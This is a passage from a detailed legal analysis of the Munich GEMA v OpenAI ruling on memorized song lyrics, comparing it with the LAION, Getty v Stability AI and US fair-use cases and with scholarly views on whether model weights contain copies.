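OpenAI also compared itself to search engines and platforms, which EU law holds liable for what others publish only if extra conditions are met. The judges considered OpenAI a direct infringer, to whom those conditions do not apply. They added that OpenAI would meet them anyway, because it played a central role, pursued profit and had known about memorization since at least 2021 (paragraph 265). That year, Carlini and colleagues published their study on extracting text from GPT-2. OpenAI's parent company had confirmed for the study that the extracted texts were in the training data. One of the study's authors worked at the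 parent company (paragraph 232).

*Like Company v Google* could change these standards. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* notes that the case gives the EU Court an opportunity to develop an infringement test for AI outputs. Szpunar has proposed one for press articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web. According to a report on his opinion in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a chatbot generally makes an article available if the article's form of expression is systematically recognizable in answers to relevant queries. The provider is responsible if this use is part of its business model or if it did not take adequate measures to prevent the use.

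"Systematically" could be a stricter condition for song lyrics than the Munich court's, which required only that retrieval be possible. GEMA's exhibits might not meet that stricter condition. OpenAI could also rely on the condition about preventive measures, though GEMA could reply that plain questions were enough to get around its measures.

### Quotation, pastiche and private copying

The text and data mining exception did not cover the chatbot's answers. OpenAI did not explain how showing lyrics to users serves an analysis, and the exception does not permit making works available to the public (paragraphs 282 and 283).

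OpenAI's defense based on the right to quote failed because a quotation must serve a purpose, such as explaining a statement or defending an opinion. The judges held that models are structurally unable to pursue such a purpose (paragraph 285), which was a broader holding than the case required. If a student asks a chatbot to explain a metaphor in "Bochum" and the answer includes the line in question, the student's purpose could justify the quotation. GEMA's lawyers had only asked for the lyrics, and the judges could have rejected the defense on that ground alone.

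Pastiche, the imitation or reuse of a work in a new creation, requires an artistic engagement with the original. The judges said that models have no personality to express and that the prompts had no artistic content (paragraph 287). The second reason might not apply to users who ask a chatbot for a parody.

The private copying exception applies only to natural persons, which OpenAI's companies are not (paragraph 289). The exception might apply if a private user had provoked the output and counted as its maker.

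### The dismissed claim over false attribution

GEMA also wanted to stop the chatbot from naming the songwriters as authors of the garbled versions. It argued that this attributed words to them that they had not written and violated their general right of personality, which protects a person's identity and reputation under German law (paragraph 65).

The claim failed on the facts for "36 Grad" and "Junge" because the chatbot had credited the bands that perform the songs, not their writers (paragraph 303). For the other seven songs, the judges held that the right of personality protects authors against being credited with somebody else's work, as with a forged painting. An altered version of an author's own work falls under a different rule, on distortion (paragraph 305). The judges also thought the answers affected the songwriters only in their professional lives, where the right protects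 them only against serious consequences such as stigmatization (paragraph 306).

To win on copyright, GEMA had to show that the chatbot's answers were still recognizably the songwriters' lyrics, but its attribution claim required them to be texts the songwriters had not written. The judges treated each answer as a whole, which helped GEMA with the first claim and hurt it with the second. Herbert Grönemeyer did not write the lines that the chatbot added to "Männer", and a court that looked at those lines separately might have taken the attribution claim more seriously.

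The loss had little practical effect, because the order already forbids the altered versions themselves. For the same reason, the judges rejected GEMA's alternative argument based on the author's right to be named (paragraph 307) and did not decide whether the answers distorted the lyrics (paragraph 292).

### Whether GEMA could have won on the outputs alone

In this part of the judgment, the judges use memorization to rule out independent creation (paragraph 238), explain what users have access to (paragraph 261), show OpenAI's central role (paragraph 265) and establish its control over the copying (paragraph 277). If the appeal court decides that the weights are not a copy, OpenAI could argue that the finding on outputs should be overturned too.

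That argument would probably fail, because these paragraphs rely on the fact that the models memorized the lyrics, not on the legal conclusion that the weights contain a reproduction. OpenAI trained the models on the lyrics, and people who supplied only a title got recognizable parts of them back. This rules out independent creation and shows that OpenAI supplied the words, so the chat history contains an ordinary copy.

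The finding that the lyrics were made available to the public is somewhat more vulnerable if the model weights are held not to contain copies. In paragraph 261, the judges treated the lyrics as available before anyone asked for them because the models had memorized them. Without a copy in the weights, it is less clear what was available before a user asked. However, the judges had said that this right does not require a stored copy, and they also relied on the answers ChatGPT gave (paragraph 263). GEMA also relied, as a fallback, on the general right of communication to the public, which the judges did not need to consider (paragraphs 62 and 73).

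GEMA could therefore probably have won an order against the outputs without persuading the court that a model is a copy. It would still have needed the evidence that simple questions produced the lyrics, because the court could not have told from the output alone whether the lyrics came from OpenAI's model or from a user who had typed them in.

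## The view that the copying done for training is the infringing act

To train GPT-4 on "Atemlos", OpenAI first had to copy the lyric into its training corpus. Many rightholders and some legal scholars think that developers infringe copyright by making such copies, whatever the model retains. If they are right, GEMA could have won without proving that GPT-4 had memorized anything.

### The argument for this view

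Copyright restricts the act of copying, regardless of what anyone later remembers. A company that photocopies a songbook for everyone on its songwriting course needs permission, even if the participants forget every verse. OpenAI's comparison of training to reading leaves out the copying, because somebody who reads a songbook in a library doesn't copy it.

This view also treats songwriters more evenly. A model is much more likely to memorize the lyrics of a hit that appears on thousands of websites than those of an album track that appears on two. The developer copied both lyrics for training, but if liability depends on memorization, only the hit's songwriter has a claim over the finished model. The book study by Cooper and colleagues suggests that a memorization requirement would leave out most authors.

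The leading German advocates of this view are the law professor Tim W. Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober. The Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of creators' organisations, commissioned their work, according to heise online's *Study for rights holders*. In *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle*, Dornis and Stober (2024) find infringement at four points. A developer copies works when collecting and storing them, training produces further copies inside the model, the chatbot may output copies, and the provider makes the works available to the public by offering the model. Only the first of these doesn't depend on what the model retains.

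Dornis and Stober argue that the text and data mining exception does not cover any of the copying done for training. They say that mining extracts semantic information, or what the works are about. A mining program might find, for example, that songs about summer often mention the sea. A language model also learns from the order of the words, because it is trained to predict each word from the words before it. A lyricist's originality lies largely in that order, so Dornis and Stober conclude that generative training uses the protected expression.

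They add that EU lawmakers did not foresee generative models when passing the exception in 2019. They also think that generative training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works and so fails the three-step test. In their view, AI output will displace much human work in news, entertainment and everyday products. A songwriter could suffer this harm even if the model never reproduced a line of their work, because a new AI-written song can replace a commissioned one.

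The practical aim is payment, and the study calls for "fair and equitable compensation" for the resources that developers use. According to heise online's *Copyright and AI training*, an interview with the two professors, AI companies want to rely on the exception partly to avoid paying creative people.

### Whether generative training counts as mining

Dornis and Stober describe training accurately, but the legal definition of text and data mining does not make their distinction between semantics and syntax. It covers information about patterns, which include regularities in word order. LG München I counted syntax rules, word choice and repetition among the things a developer may extract (paragraph 202).

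The study also says that training leaves a representation of the training data in the model, and that this representation amounts to a copy. The extraction research supports this only for works the model has memorized.

The historical argument is stronger, since lawmakers in 2019 could have known about machine learning without imagining ChatGPT. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires model providers to respect opt-outs from the mining exception, which would be strange if the exception never applied to generative models. Dornis and Stober reply that lawmakers can hardly have clearly intended to widen the exception retroactively, but this doesn't explain why the Act refers to the exception at all.

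The best argument for this view relies on the three-step test, because it concerns competition from AI output and does not require any copy in the weights. In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar provisionally disagrees with this argument.

In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, Stober and Dornis (2025) acknowledge that they are in the minority and that the prevailing view in Europe is that the mining exception applies. Stieper (2025), in *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training*, lists the regional courts in Hamburg and Munich among the supporters of that view. The Munich judges, however, wrote that no high court had settled the scope of the exception and that no view had clearly prevailed (paragraph 233).

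EU law already firmly supports a narrower version of this view. A company that copies a lyric into a commercial training corpus in Germany normally infringes copyright at that moment if the rightsholder has validly opted out or the company lacks lawful access, even if the model retains none of the lyric.

### What the Munich court said about training copies

The Munich court's order forbids OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from showing them in a chatbot's answers. The order doesn't mention the copies in the training corpus, because GEMA had not sued over them. Some reports overstate the order by saying that the court banned training on protected works.

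The judges accepted that the mining exception applies to AI training and covers the copies needed to compile a corpus (paragraphs 193 and 196 to 200), and Förster summarizes the judgment the same way in his slides. But the judges did not decide whether OpenAI's own corpus copies were lawful, which would have required examining how OpenAI had obtained the lyrics and whether GEMA had validly opted out.

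In paragraph 193, the judges excluded from the exception only the copies that remain in the model. The summary above the judgment in the Bavarian database may be one source of confusion. The database's editors wrote that the exception covers copies made in preparing the training material, but not those made in training the model. Read alone, this suggests that all unlicensed training is unlawful.

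The judges come closest to a ban in paragraph 209, where they say that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works if no developer can prevent memorization. Taken literally, this would give Dornis and Stober nearly the result they want, but for a different reason. They deny that generative training is mining, whereas the judges would withdraw the permission to mine because memorization is a side effect of training. But the statement is conditional and isn't part of the order.

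For the nine lyrics, the order may still work much like a ban on training. OpenAI said that it couldn't make a finished model unlearn a particular text. The judges refused it a grace period, partly because training a new model takes six months by OpenAI's own account, and it could have done so since GEMA's warning letter (paragraph 229). The surest way to keep the lyrics out of a new model is to leave them, and near-copies from other websites, out of the training corpus.

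The judges also noted that OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking a license (paragraph 228). A ruling about memorization can therefore give rightholders some of the bargaining power they want from a ruling about training. This power is greatest for famous works, which developers have the most reason to fear their models will memorize. OpenAI called GEMA's licensing model for generative AI unreasonable, and GEMA replied that this licensing model covers musical songs and not the lyrics in this case (paragraph 224).

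The judgment doesn't say why GEMA left the corpus out of its claim. To sue over the corpus, GEMA would have had to show that OpenAI had copied the lyrics in Germany, and probably that GEMA's disputed opt-out was valid. Suing over the model was easier on both points, because OpenAI ran the models on a server in Germany and the judges considered the opt-out irrelevant to the copies in the weights.

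### The LAION case in Hamburg

German courts have considered training data directly in a suit by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a non-profit association. LAION publishes a free dataset for training image generators, which is essentially a table of links to pictures on the web with a description of each. To check whether a description matched its picture, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from an image agency's website, and he sued over that download.

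The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit on 27 September 2024. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, also in Hamburg, dismissed the plaintiff's appeal on 10 December 2025, partly for different reasons.

| Question | Regional court (2024) | Higher regional court (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the general mining exception apply? | Left open | Yes |
| Was the agency's opt-out machine-readable? | Possibly, but left open | No |
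| Does the research exception apply? | Yes | Yes |

The case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* notes that the regional court regarded LAION's download as a reproduction that needed an exception. Pukas and Nordemann (2024) report in *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* that the exemption for temporary copies was not enough. The training-copy theory succeeded on this point, since LAION needed an exception even for a copy that served only to compare a picture with a line of text.

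The regional court relied on the research exception, which does not allow rightholders to opt out. It suggested in passing that an opt-out written in ordinary language might be machine-readable. Law360 reported that lawyers expected this remark to come up on appeal.

The appeal court rejected the agency's opt-out because it was not in the required machine-readable form. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court's press release, adds that, apart from its form, the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own because he marketed his pictures through the agency. That reasoning might help GEMA answer OpenAI's objection that GEMA had no authority to opt out for songwriters. The ruling on form might hurt GEMA, because OpenAI also objects that the notice on GEMA's website is not in the required machine-readable form.

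On the research exception, the appeal court held that compiling a dataset is applied research if it is methodical and aims at later knowledge. It made no difference that companies could also use the dataset, because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. The ruling seems to let a non-profit help companies prepare for commercial training that rightholders have refused to permit, but this help is limited because the dataset contains only links. A company that wants to train on the pictures must download them itself, and those new copies need their own exception.

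Neither court had a trained model before it. Pesch (2025), in *The case of LAION*, observes that the first ruling concerned only dataset preparation, although the judges also discussed training more broadly. Checking captions against pictures is also much closer to ordinary analysis than training a model to write lyrics, so a court could accept the checking as mining and still agree with Dornis and Stober about the training.

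The appeal court allowed a further appeal, and *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That court may therefore rule on copies made for datasets before it has to consider copies in model weights.

### Training copies and fair use in the United States

American courts usually start by asking whether making the training copies was fair use. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify.

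In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v Anthropic, a suit by book authors, that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) calls the resulting $1.5 billion settlement, approved in July 2026, a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the settlement is better evidence of what acquiring pirated books can cost.

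Meta won Kadrey v Meta the same month, mainly because the authors had not proved harm to the market for their books. Taylor Wessing quotes the finding that the authors' expert could not get any of Meta's models to output more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books, even with prompts designed to extract text. This fits the later finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized hardly any of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The author of a heavily memorized book might have had a stronger case.

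EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case. Rightholders are now asking a New York court not to follow them in consolidated copyright suits against OpenAI. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that AI training is not transformative and that "robust licensing markets" for it already exist, so unlicensed training costs rightholders money. The licensing argument is somewhat circular, since developers have more reason to buy licenses if courts are likely to require them. But existing deals show that at least some developers can obtain training material by paying for it.

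The first American appeal ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Thomson Reuters had sued ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. ROSS's contractors used thousands of them to write questions for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with passages from judgments and labelled the passages by how well they answered it.

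In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit held that ROSS's copying of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had copied them for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. It also had about ten million free judgments from which it could have written its own questions. The court answered ROSS's convenience argument by saying: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

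*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is the clearest judicial support so far for the training-copy theory. The court held ROSS liable for copying Westlaw headnotes, even though its system showed users only public-domain passages from judgments. The court did not need to find a copy of the headnotes inside the model.

It is less clear how far the ruling helps songwriters against OpenAI. The court emphasized that ROSS's system was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general chatbot also has many purposes besides competing with lyric sites, and its developer can argue more plausibly that training requires vast amounts of protected text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks generative AI companies should take the ruling as a warning. Authors Alliance's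 *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes it as a disservice to fair use. Mills overstates the ruling by presenting it as a rule against unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, since the court summed up its reasons in terms of ROSS's purpose and direct competition.

The ruling may not stand, either. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case.

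### Works that were never memorized and models trained abroad

The training-copy theory covers every work in the corpus, so a claimant doesn't have to extract anything from the model. A developer also can't escape liability by adding an output filter or reducing memorization. The claimant does have to prove that the work was in the corpus, and if the model did not memorize it, there may be no output suggesting that it was.

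The location of training is a bigger obstacle, because a developer can compile its corpus and train its model in a country with broader copyright exceptions. Dornis and Stober accept that German and European law does not apply to training abroad, but they argue that a provider who offers the finished model to users in Germany makes the works inside it available there. This argument requires the model to contain the works, and the evidence supports this only for works it has memorized. For a model trained in the United States, the theory therefore loses its main advantage over the Munich court's approach, and a songwriter whose song the model did not memorize has no claim in Germany over the training.

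## The view that weights hold no copy and only outputs can infringe

When a developer trains a model abroad, a German claim over the finished model depends on what the weights contain. OpenAI says they contain no works. Several scholars agree at least in part, and some think copyright should apply to a model only when protected text appears in its answers.

In Munich, OpenAI also argued that the user makes any copy that appears in an answer. Together with its argument that the weights hold no copy, this would mean that OpenAI infringed nothing after compiling the training corpus. The two arguments are independent, so the one about the weights is worth considering even for people who reject the one about users.

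### OpenAI's case

OpenAI told LG München I that the weights reflect relationships and patterns the model learned among all the tokens in its training corpus (paragraph 76). Training on Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" shifts many weights slightly, and training on weather reports, travel blogs and other songs shifts the same weights again. A weight's final value is its starting value plus all these shifts. Nobody can tell from the final value alone which part came from Mey's song.

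OpenAI concluded that no single parameter represents a particular text, and that several parameters together do not represent one either (paragraph 96). The first claim is right, but the second does not follow. If two numbers add up to 10 and the first is 4 larger than the second, they must be 7 and 3, although neither statement contains a 7 or a 3. Billions of weights can likewise jointly determine a text that cannot be read from any single weight. They do this only for some texts, so GEMA needed evidence about these nine lyrics in particular.

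OpenAI also argued that the model contains no probabilities until it processes a prompt, and that the prompt determines how a sequence of words comes together (paragraph 78). This is a serious argument, because a machine can produce an output without storing it. A pocket calculator, for example, displays 56 when someone types 7 × 8, but it doesn't store every product it can compute.

However, the calculator gets 56 from a general rule that also gives every other product, whereas no general rule of German leads from the title "Über den Wolken" to the words of the song. Those words are one writer's choices, and GEMA's lawyers typed only the title, so a system that supplied the words in the right order must have got them from somewhere other than the prompt.

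OpenAI also denied that a model works like a database, in which a user's question retrieves a stored entry (paragraph 80). It said that correct facts in an answer can result from statistical training on large amounts of text (paragraph 81). That is a reasonable account of how a model can name the capital of France, and lyrics may well come out by the same mechanism. But lyrics, unlike facts, are not free for anyone to use, so a mechanism that is harmless for facts can require permission for lyrics.

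OpenAI said that nobody can make a trained model unlearn specific content (paragraph 84). This implies that the content has had a lasting effect, which fits poorly with the idea that nothing of a particular text remains. OpenAI can reply that a text may permanently influence the weights without being in them, and this is probably true of most training texts. The reply is much less convincing for a text that the model outputs when a user gives its title, because the lasting effect then includes the wording.

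OpenAI also said that by relying on "memorization", GEMA had conceded that outputs cannot prove a physical fixation (paragraph 97). GEMA had not conceded this, because it defined memorization as a state in which the model contains fixed training data (paragraph 35).

OpenAI's account is still a good reason not to call a model a copy of its entire corpus. The Munich judges, who found copies of nine lyrics, did not make that claim.

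### The appeal

Preiss and Hersey expect memorization to be the main issue in OpenAI's appeal, for which the company has also stressed the ruling's wider effects.

OpenAI told the Munich judges that an order against copies in the model would force it to close its German operations, and that GEMA should therefore have to provide security based on OpenAI's German revenue before enforcing the order (paragraph 117). Such security compensates the losing party if an appeal court later overturns the judgment. The judges set it at €200,000 for each of the two parts of the injunction, which suggests that they did not expect a shutdown.

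The size of the consequences could influence how broadly the appeal court reads "reproduction", or whether it considers the injunction proportionate, but it is not evidence of whether the weights contain a lyric. OpenAI may have more success challenging the legal reasoning than the findings of fact, because German appeal courts normally accept the lower court's findings unless they have specific reasons to doubt them. OpenAI could accept that ChatGPT produced the lyrics and argue that the ability to generate a text is not a fixation of it.

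### Getty Images v Stability AI

Critics of the Munich judgment often cite a ruling that the High Court of England and Wales gave a week earlier, on 4 November 2025. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions.

Getty had dropped much of its case by the time of the ruling. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned its copyright claims over training and outputs. Norton Rose Fulbright inaccurately reports that the court dismissed the training claims. Mondaq notes that the judge had wording added to her order to make clear that the court had not decided them.

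That left a claim for secondary infringement. English law distinguishes between making an unlawful copy and dealing in copies made by someone else, for example by importing pirated DVDs. The dealer is liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the article was an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion itself was such a copy, and that Stability had imported it into the UK and distributed it there (Popple and Acton, 2026).

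*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible. A downloadable file of weights could therefore be an infringing copy in principle.

Getty then argued that only the making of the article mattered, so if training in the UK would have infringed copyright, the resulting model was an infringing copy whether or not any photograph remained in it. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, describes this argument as the crux of Getty's case.

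The judge rejected Getty's reading because an infringing copy has to be a copy. Suppose a cook photocopies fifty cookbooks without permission, studies them and writes a new one in her own words. The photocopies infringe copyright, but the new book does not contain the old ones. On Getty's reading, someone who imported the new book might still be dealing in an infringing copy.

According to Adde (2026), the judge in *Getty Images v Stability AI* found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. In Norton Rose Fulbright's view, the technical argument that weights are statistical representations was decisive for the outcome.

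Stable Diffusion had, however, learned to reproduce Getty's watermark. The mark appeared in some of its outputs, and the judge found a limited trade mark infringement on that ground. The model probably learned the mark because it was on a huge number of training images, much as a famous lyric appears on many websites. But the watermark is separate from the photographs, so its appearance in outputs was no evidence that the model had memorized any of them.

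In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) quotes her view that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

### Whether the English ruling conflicts with Munich

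Norton Rose Fulbright says the two rulings contrast sharply, and Andres Guadamuz, on TechnoLlama, calls the storage of copies "a huge point of disagreement" between them. The outcomes differ, but the cases were also different.

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the model | Stability dealt in an imported infringing copy | OpenAI reproduced lyrics in the model |
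| Works | Photographs from an agency's collection | Nine song lyrics |
| Claimant's view of the weights | They need not contain a copy | They contain the lyrics |
| Main evidence from outputs | Watermarks, for the trade mark claim | Lyrics in reply to plain questions |
| Finding | No photographs in the weights | All nine lyrics in the weights |

The most important difference is what the claimants tried to prove. Getty framed its argument to avoid having to prove a stored copy, whereas GEMA set out to prove that the model stored copies of nine lyrics. A judge could accept both findings without contradiction, since one model may have memorized a lyric while another has memorized none of the photographs at issue.

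The courts' general remarks about weights are harder to reconcile. The English judge may have meant that statistical values cannot be a copy of anything. That reasoning would also have protected GPT-4, and the Munich judges expressly took the opposite view (paragraph 183). She more plausibly meant only that Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain Getty's photographs, since her finding rested on the evidence about that one model. On that reading, a songwriter with evidence like GEMA's could still win in England. GPT-4 did reproduce lyrics, whereas Wyczik quotes the judge as saying that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" the images.

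Neither outcome of the English appeal would establish that memorized text is not a copy. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy even though it contains no works. That goes further than the Munich judgment and is close to the view that the copies made during training are what matter. If Getty loses, English law will require a stored copy, and a later claimant can try to prove that a model contains one.

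### Incidental memorization

Wyczik's main objection is that memorization is incidental. Developers want a model to generalize, and anyone who wanted to store song lyrics would choose a far better method.

This describes developers' aims correctly, but a copy can exist even if nobody wanted one. A tourist who films a street and happens to record a busker's song has still recorded the song. An exception may excuse the recording. Wyczik wants an exception to cover models, but he himself writes of "any copies contained within their statistical representations", so his argument is better suited to justifying a copy than to denying that one exists.

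In a related objection, Frosio criticizes how the court allocated liability and points out that ChatGPT is a general-purpose system that can help with homework, draft emails and write code. That may matter when a court decides who is responsible for an answer, but it has little bearing on what is in the weights, since a general-purpose hard disk can also contain a pirated song.

Wyczik also argues that language models lack the capacity to store entire works verbatim. He cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that these models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, while its training data may run to hundreds of gigabytes.

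A model's limited capacity keeps it from memorizing everything, but it can still memorize a few famous texts in full. A lyric of 250 words takes up roughly 1.5 kilobytes as plain text, so 450 megabytes would hold about 300,000 such lyrics even without compression. At the same capacity per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes. The first *Harry Potter* novel, which one such model has almost completely memorized, needs less than half a megabyte.

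He also inaccurately says that the court found an infringement, even without a physical copy in the model, because the lyrics could be reconstructed. The court did require a physical copy, and it found that the parameters physically embody the lyrics (paragraph 182), though one can reject that finding.

Wyczik proposes a more useful test, which would recognize a copy only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. He wants this partly to keep lawyers from debating again whether a link is a copy, and he admits that it does not completely solve the problem of memorization. Asking a chatbot for a song's words is normal use, so the nine lyrics would probably count as copies under his test, and it would not help OpenAI in this case. But the test would exclude a text that only an engineer with full access to the parameters could recover, while the Munich judges would still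 call that text a copy (paragraph 189).

In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń asks whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" should count as reproduction. Indirect perception is enough for reproduction, so how the work is encoded matters less than whether people can extract it from the model.

Finally, Wyczik wants courts to demand systematic evidence, such as repeated extraction, long matching sequences and token probabilities. This is good advice for cases where the outputs are shorter or rarer than in GEMA's case. He also lists economic harm, but harm is not part of the definition of reproduction in Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive. It is relevant to exceptions and damages.

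### Whether getting a text out proves that a copy was in

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, offer the most careful technical version of the no-copy view. The paper, by computer scientists and legal scholars in Israel, deals mainly with American law. They accept that models encode information about their training data, and that some models do contain copies, such as nearest-neighbour programs, which keep all their training examples and compare each new case with them. But they dispute that a successful reconstruction shows a language model to be a copy.

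The argument starts from how people use ordinary files. A PDF counts as a copy of a book because standard software reproduces the book from it exactly. If somebody encrypts the PDF and nobody has the key, the file contains just as much information but is arguably no longer a copy. On this reasoning, a file is a copy only if people can retrieve the work from it.

This argument is persuasive, and it fits the German requirement that a fixation be able to make the work perceptible. But it does not help OpenAI much, because in the Munich case the "key" was a song title, which fans know, and the software was the chatbot that OpenAI supplies to the public.

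Haviv and colleagues also argue that reconstruction can depend on what the person doing it already knows. Researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by giving the model other passages of the novel, and Getty obtained its watermark by imitating the exact structure of its own captions. Haviv and colleagues compare this to recovering a deleted file from a hard disk. An expert may be able to do so with special techniques and prior knowledge, but that does not make the disk the same as one that still stores the file.

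The disk example helps them less than it seems to, because deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so an expert who recovers them has found a copy that was there all along. The example would help them more if most of the data were gone and the expert filled the gaps from memory, because much of the result would then come from the expert.

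Studies of brain activity illustrate that second situation. Researchers have used brain scans to reconstruct images that people were looking at. The scans contain information about the images, but the software that interprets the scans has already learned what natural images look like and fills in missing details. Haviv and colleagues say that nobody should infer from this that the brain contains a copy of the image.

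The same caution applies to a language model if the prompt supplies much of the text, as in OpenAI's riddle, or if a good guess could supply the rest. But it does not explain how a model produces a whole verse when the user supplies only a title.

Haviv and colleagues want researchers to develop a formal test that works like an "oblivious PDF reader", a neutral procedure that extracts a text without prior knowledge of it. GEMA's questions come fairly close to that standard. Extraction studies that supply the preceding 50 tokens of a book meet it less well, even where they are good evidence of memorization in the technical sense.

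The paper also relies on the American volition requirement, under which a company is directly liable only for copying caused by its own deliberate conduct. In Cablevision, a court held that subscribers to a television recording service made the copies, because they selected the programs and the system only carried out their commands. Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction likewise takes deliberate effort by the user.

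The volition argument may be a defence to claims over outputs, subject to the different German rules on who controls the copying. It does not work for the weights. Volition concerns who made a copy, so it cannot show that the weights don't contain one. If GPT-4 contained "Atemlos", the copy was made during training, before anyone typed a prompt, and OpenAI trained the model deliberately.

The paper also discusses several mathematical results indicating that some learning tasks are impossible unless the model retains information about its training examples. Haviv and colleagues point out that such results often show only that some information remains, not which information. Which information remains matters because copyright protects expression but not ideas or facts, so these results alone are not a sound basis for inferring infringement. Comparing a lyric with a chatbot's answer does identify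 the expression, at least for the words that match.

They conclude that researchers should assess copyright risk in outputs. One advantage is that this catches infringements that don't involve memorizing a particular work. For example, an image model can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a new pose without reproducing any training image, and the picture may still infringe the rights in the character. A test for memorized images alone would miss it. But this is a reason to examine both outputs and weights, as the Munich court did.

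The paper's warning about method is the part that holds up. A reconstruction is evidence of a copy only to the extent that the words came from the model, so courts should ask how much the prompt and the extraction procedure contributed.

### Using a work as a work

Some theorists would place copies in the weights outside copyright even if the weights did contain the text. Haviv and colleagues summarize this position and name Abraham Drassinower and Alain Strowel among its supporters. On this view, copyright concerns works as communication between authors and audiences, and purely technical copying does not use a work "as a work" because it communicates nothing.

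Suppose a printer manufacturer prints a songbook a thousand times to test for paper jams, then shreds every page unread. It has made a thousand copies, but any other text would have served just as well. Oren Bracha makes a related argument about generative AI. He argues that focusing on the physical side of copying misses the expression that copyright protects.

This view is attractive as a theory of what copyright is for, and it would explain why training on a text that the model never outputs seems different from selling the text. As an account of current EU law, however, it would make the exceptions for transient copies and for text and data mining largely unnecessary, as would any attempt to exclude incidental copies from the reproduction right. Haviv and colleagues themselves say that many scholars in this tradition want copyright policy to shift, which is an argument to put to lawmakers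 more than to the Munich appeal court.

Even on its own terms, the theory does not clearly favour OpenAI, because the company uses the weights to answer people. When somebody asks for the words of "Bochum", a songwriter's expression reaches a reader. A supporter could reply that the communication happens only in the answer, so the weights are still just a technical means and only the output infringes. But the same could be said of a printing plate, which nobody reads but which exists to put a text in front of readers. The theory is strongest when the provider never lets anyone see the memorized text.

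### Guadamuz and the line at the output

Andres Guadamuz takes a position between the court and its critics. He finds the judgment useful because it confirms that the ordinary reproduction right can apply to copies in a model, and he regards this as normal technological neutrality. He welcomes the distinction between analysing works and memorizing them but disagrees with some of the court's conclusions.

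He stresses that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorization. However, the judges gave separate legal reasons for treating memorization as reproduction, so they did not confuse the two.

Guadamuz would look for infringement only in outputs, because he considers them the only evidence of memorization. In practice this is nearly right, since few rightholders can inspect a commercial model's weights, and he observes that they seem to win only when they can point to a reproduction in the model's answers. But researchers can also use token probabilities as evidence of memorization.

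Finding evidence in the outputs also doesn't establish that the infringement occurred there. A customs officer may have to play an unlabelled disc to discover that it contains a pirated album, but the album was already on the disc. To justify an output-only rule, Guadamuz would need another reason why a text in the weights should not count until somebody sees it. The theory of using a work as a work offers one, but it fits current EU law poorly.

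Guadamuz's rule and the court's give the same result for the nine lyrics, because ChatGPT displayed recognizable parts of all of them. They give different results for a memorized lyric that OpenAI blocks completely from outputs. The Munich court would still treat that lyric as a copy. Guadamuz says that training will be fine as long as outputs do not reproduce the training works, so under his rule there would be no infringement.

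## The view that weights can hold a copy, and how easily the work must come out

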